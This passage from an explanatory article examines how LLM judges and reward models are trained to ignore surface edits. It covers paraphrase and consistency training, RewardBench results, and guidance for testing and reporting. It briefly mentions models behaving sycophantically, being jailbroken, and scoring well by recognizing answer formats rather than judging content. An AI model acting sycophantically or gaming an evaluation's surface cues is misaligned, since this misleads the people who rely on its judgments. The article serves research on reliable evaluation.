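The first term penalizes wrong scores, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores for an answer and its paraphrase. They set $\alpha$ to 10. Then they tested the model on the original RewardBench pairs and on versions with 28 kinds of alteration, such as typos and added quotation marks. The table shows how often the model preferred the better answer.

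| Questions | Original texts, standard training | Original texts, with paraphrases | Altered texts, standard training | Altered texts, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on altered texts improved in three of the four categories, even though the training had used only paraphrases. But accuracy on the original texts fell in all four. For safety questions, the gap between original and altered texts shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 even though accuracy fell on both, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

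Some of the lost accuracy may not have reflected an ability to judge answers. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct answer always has its result in a box and the wrong one always has it under a heading, so a model can score well by recognizing the format.

Consistency training applies the same idea to a model's whole reply. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One trains the model to answer a request containing an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion, the same way it answers the request without the cue. The other trains the model's internal activations to match across the two requests. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two methods that match other internal quantities.

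For a judge, the cue could be "I wrote this". The target is the judge's own reply to the request without that cue, so this training can't teach the judge to notice anything it missed in that reply. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also cites an experiment by Africa and Mani in which this training worsened faults a model already had, and *Position* (2026) says sycophancy can be one of them.

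### Why invariance alone can produce a judge that notices nothing

The second term in Wu and colleagues' formula is zero for a judge that gives every text the same score. Only the first term prevents the judge from scoring this way, and it has relatively little influence when $\alpha$ is large.

Faulty paraphrases make this worse. Suppose texts vary in the strength of their argument, $q$, with variance $V$, and the correct score is $q$. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve $q$ but accidentally changes it by a random amount with variance $\eta^2$. If the judge's score is $aq$, training minimizes

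$$(a-1)^2V+\alpha a^2\eta^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{V}{V+\alpha\eta^2}.$$

With $\alpha=10$ and accidental changes with only 5% of the variance of $q$, $a$ is 0.67, so the judge's score moves a third less than it should when the argument itself changes. Real judges are more complicated, but the danger is the same. If paraphrases often drop the word "may", training on them makes the judge ignore whether the word is there, and Chen and colleagues' judges already missed most removed hedges.

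A judge can also look unbiased because it gives almost everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a model built for reviewing papers, did this when Ji and colleagues gave it a fixed set of background papers. Style changed its scores by only 0.08 points, but the model also never scored the better content higher.

The solution is to train the judge on damaged texts as well. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a model list the qualities that matter for each question and then write versions of the answers with one quality improved or damaged. They trained the judge to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore surface features without relying on paraphrases, they also paired two answers with an unrelated question and labelled the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so any preference between them must come from something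 like length or style.

Training on damaged and improved answers together with ties raised a Gemma 2 9B model's accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. The method also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text. Leaving out the ties gave worse results. Accuracy on altered texts was still about a fifth lower than on the originals. The models were small and judged chatbot answers, and the method hasn't had an equivalent test on essays.

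### Testing the corrected judge

A tester who tries several remedies and keeps the best one needs new texts to measure how well it works. Suppose the tester tries ten instructions, none of which changes the effect of polishing, and estimates the effect under each with a standard error of 0.06. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to reduce the effect by about 0.09 points through luck alone, and that apparent improvement would vanish on new texts.

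The edits should be new too. If the remedy involved paraphrases, the retest should include other surface edits, such as typos, changes of register and paraphrases by a different model. It should also include new substantive edits, such as deleted evidence if the first test used overstated claims. The tool by Dev and colleagues can generate both surface and substantive edits.

The tester should then compare $S$ and $R$ before and after the remedy. Suppose a judge kept its verdict after 80% of surface edits and changed it after 50% of substantive ones, and after the remedy the figures are 95% and 30%. The judge now changes its verdict less often after both kinds of edit, and the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 25, so the remedy has mostly made it less responsive.

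A judge that passes needs another test whenever the model behind it changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted in every pair, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Marking the same 20 essays with both models was usually enough to detect each of the four larger shifts, but the smallest took about 100 essays. An update could also change how a judge responds to polish without changing its average mark, so the tester should rerun some of the edits as well.

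### What a published test should report

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge can correlate well with people overall and still change its verdict on individual texts, so a correlation isn't enough. A published test should include:

- the exact model version, dates, settings, instruction and rubric
- the criterion, and who decided which edits should affect it
- where the texts came from, how many there were, and whether the judge's own scores played any part in choosing them
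- how the edits were made, how many failed the checks, and the edited texts themselves where copyright allows
- how much the judge's verdicts varied when it saw the same version again
- the average change for each kind of edit in points on the scale, with an interval, and the flip rate with any pass mark
- $S$ and $R$ as separate numbers
- how much human readers' marks changed after the same edits
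- every remedy the tester tried, including those that didn't work, with results on unseen texts
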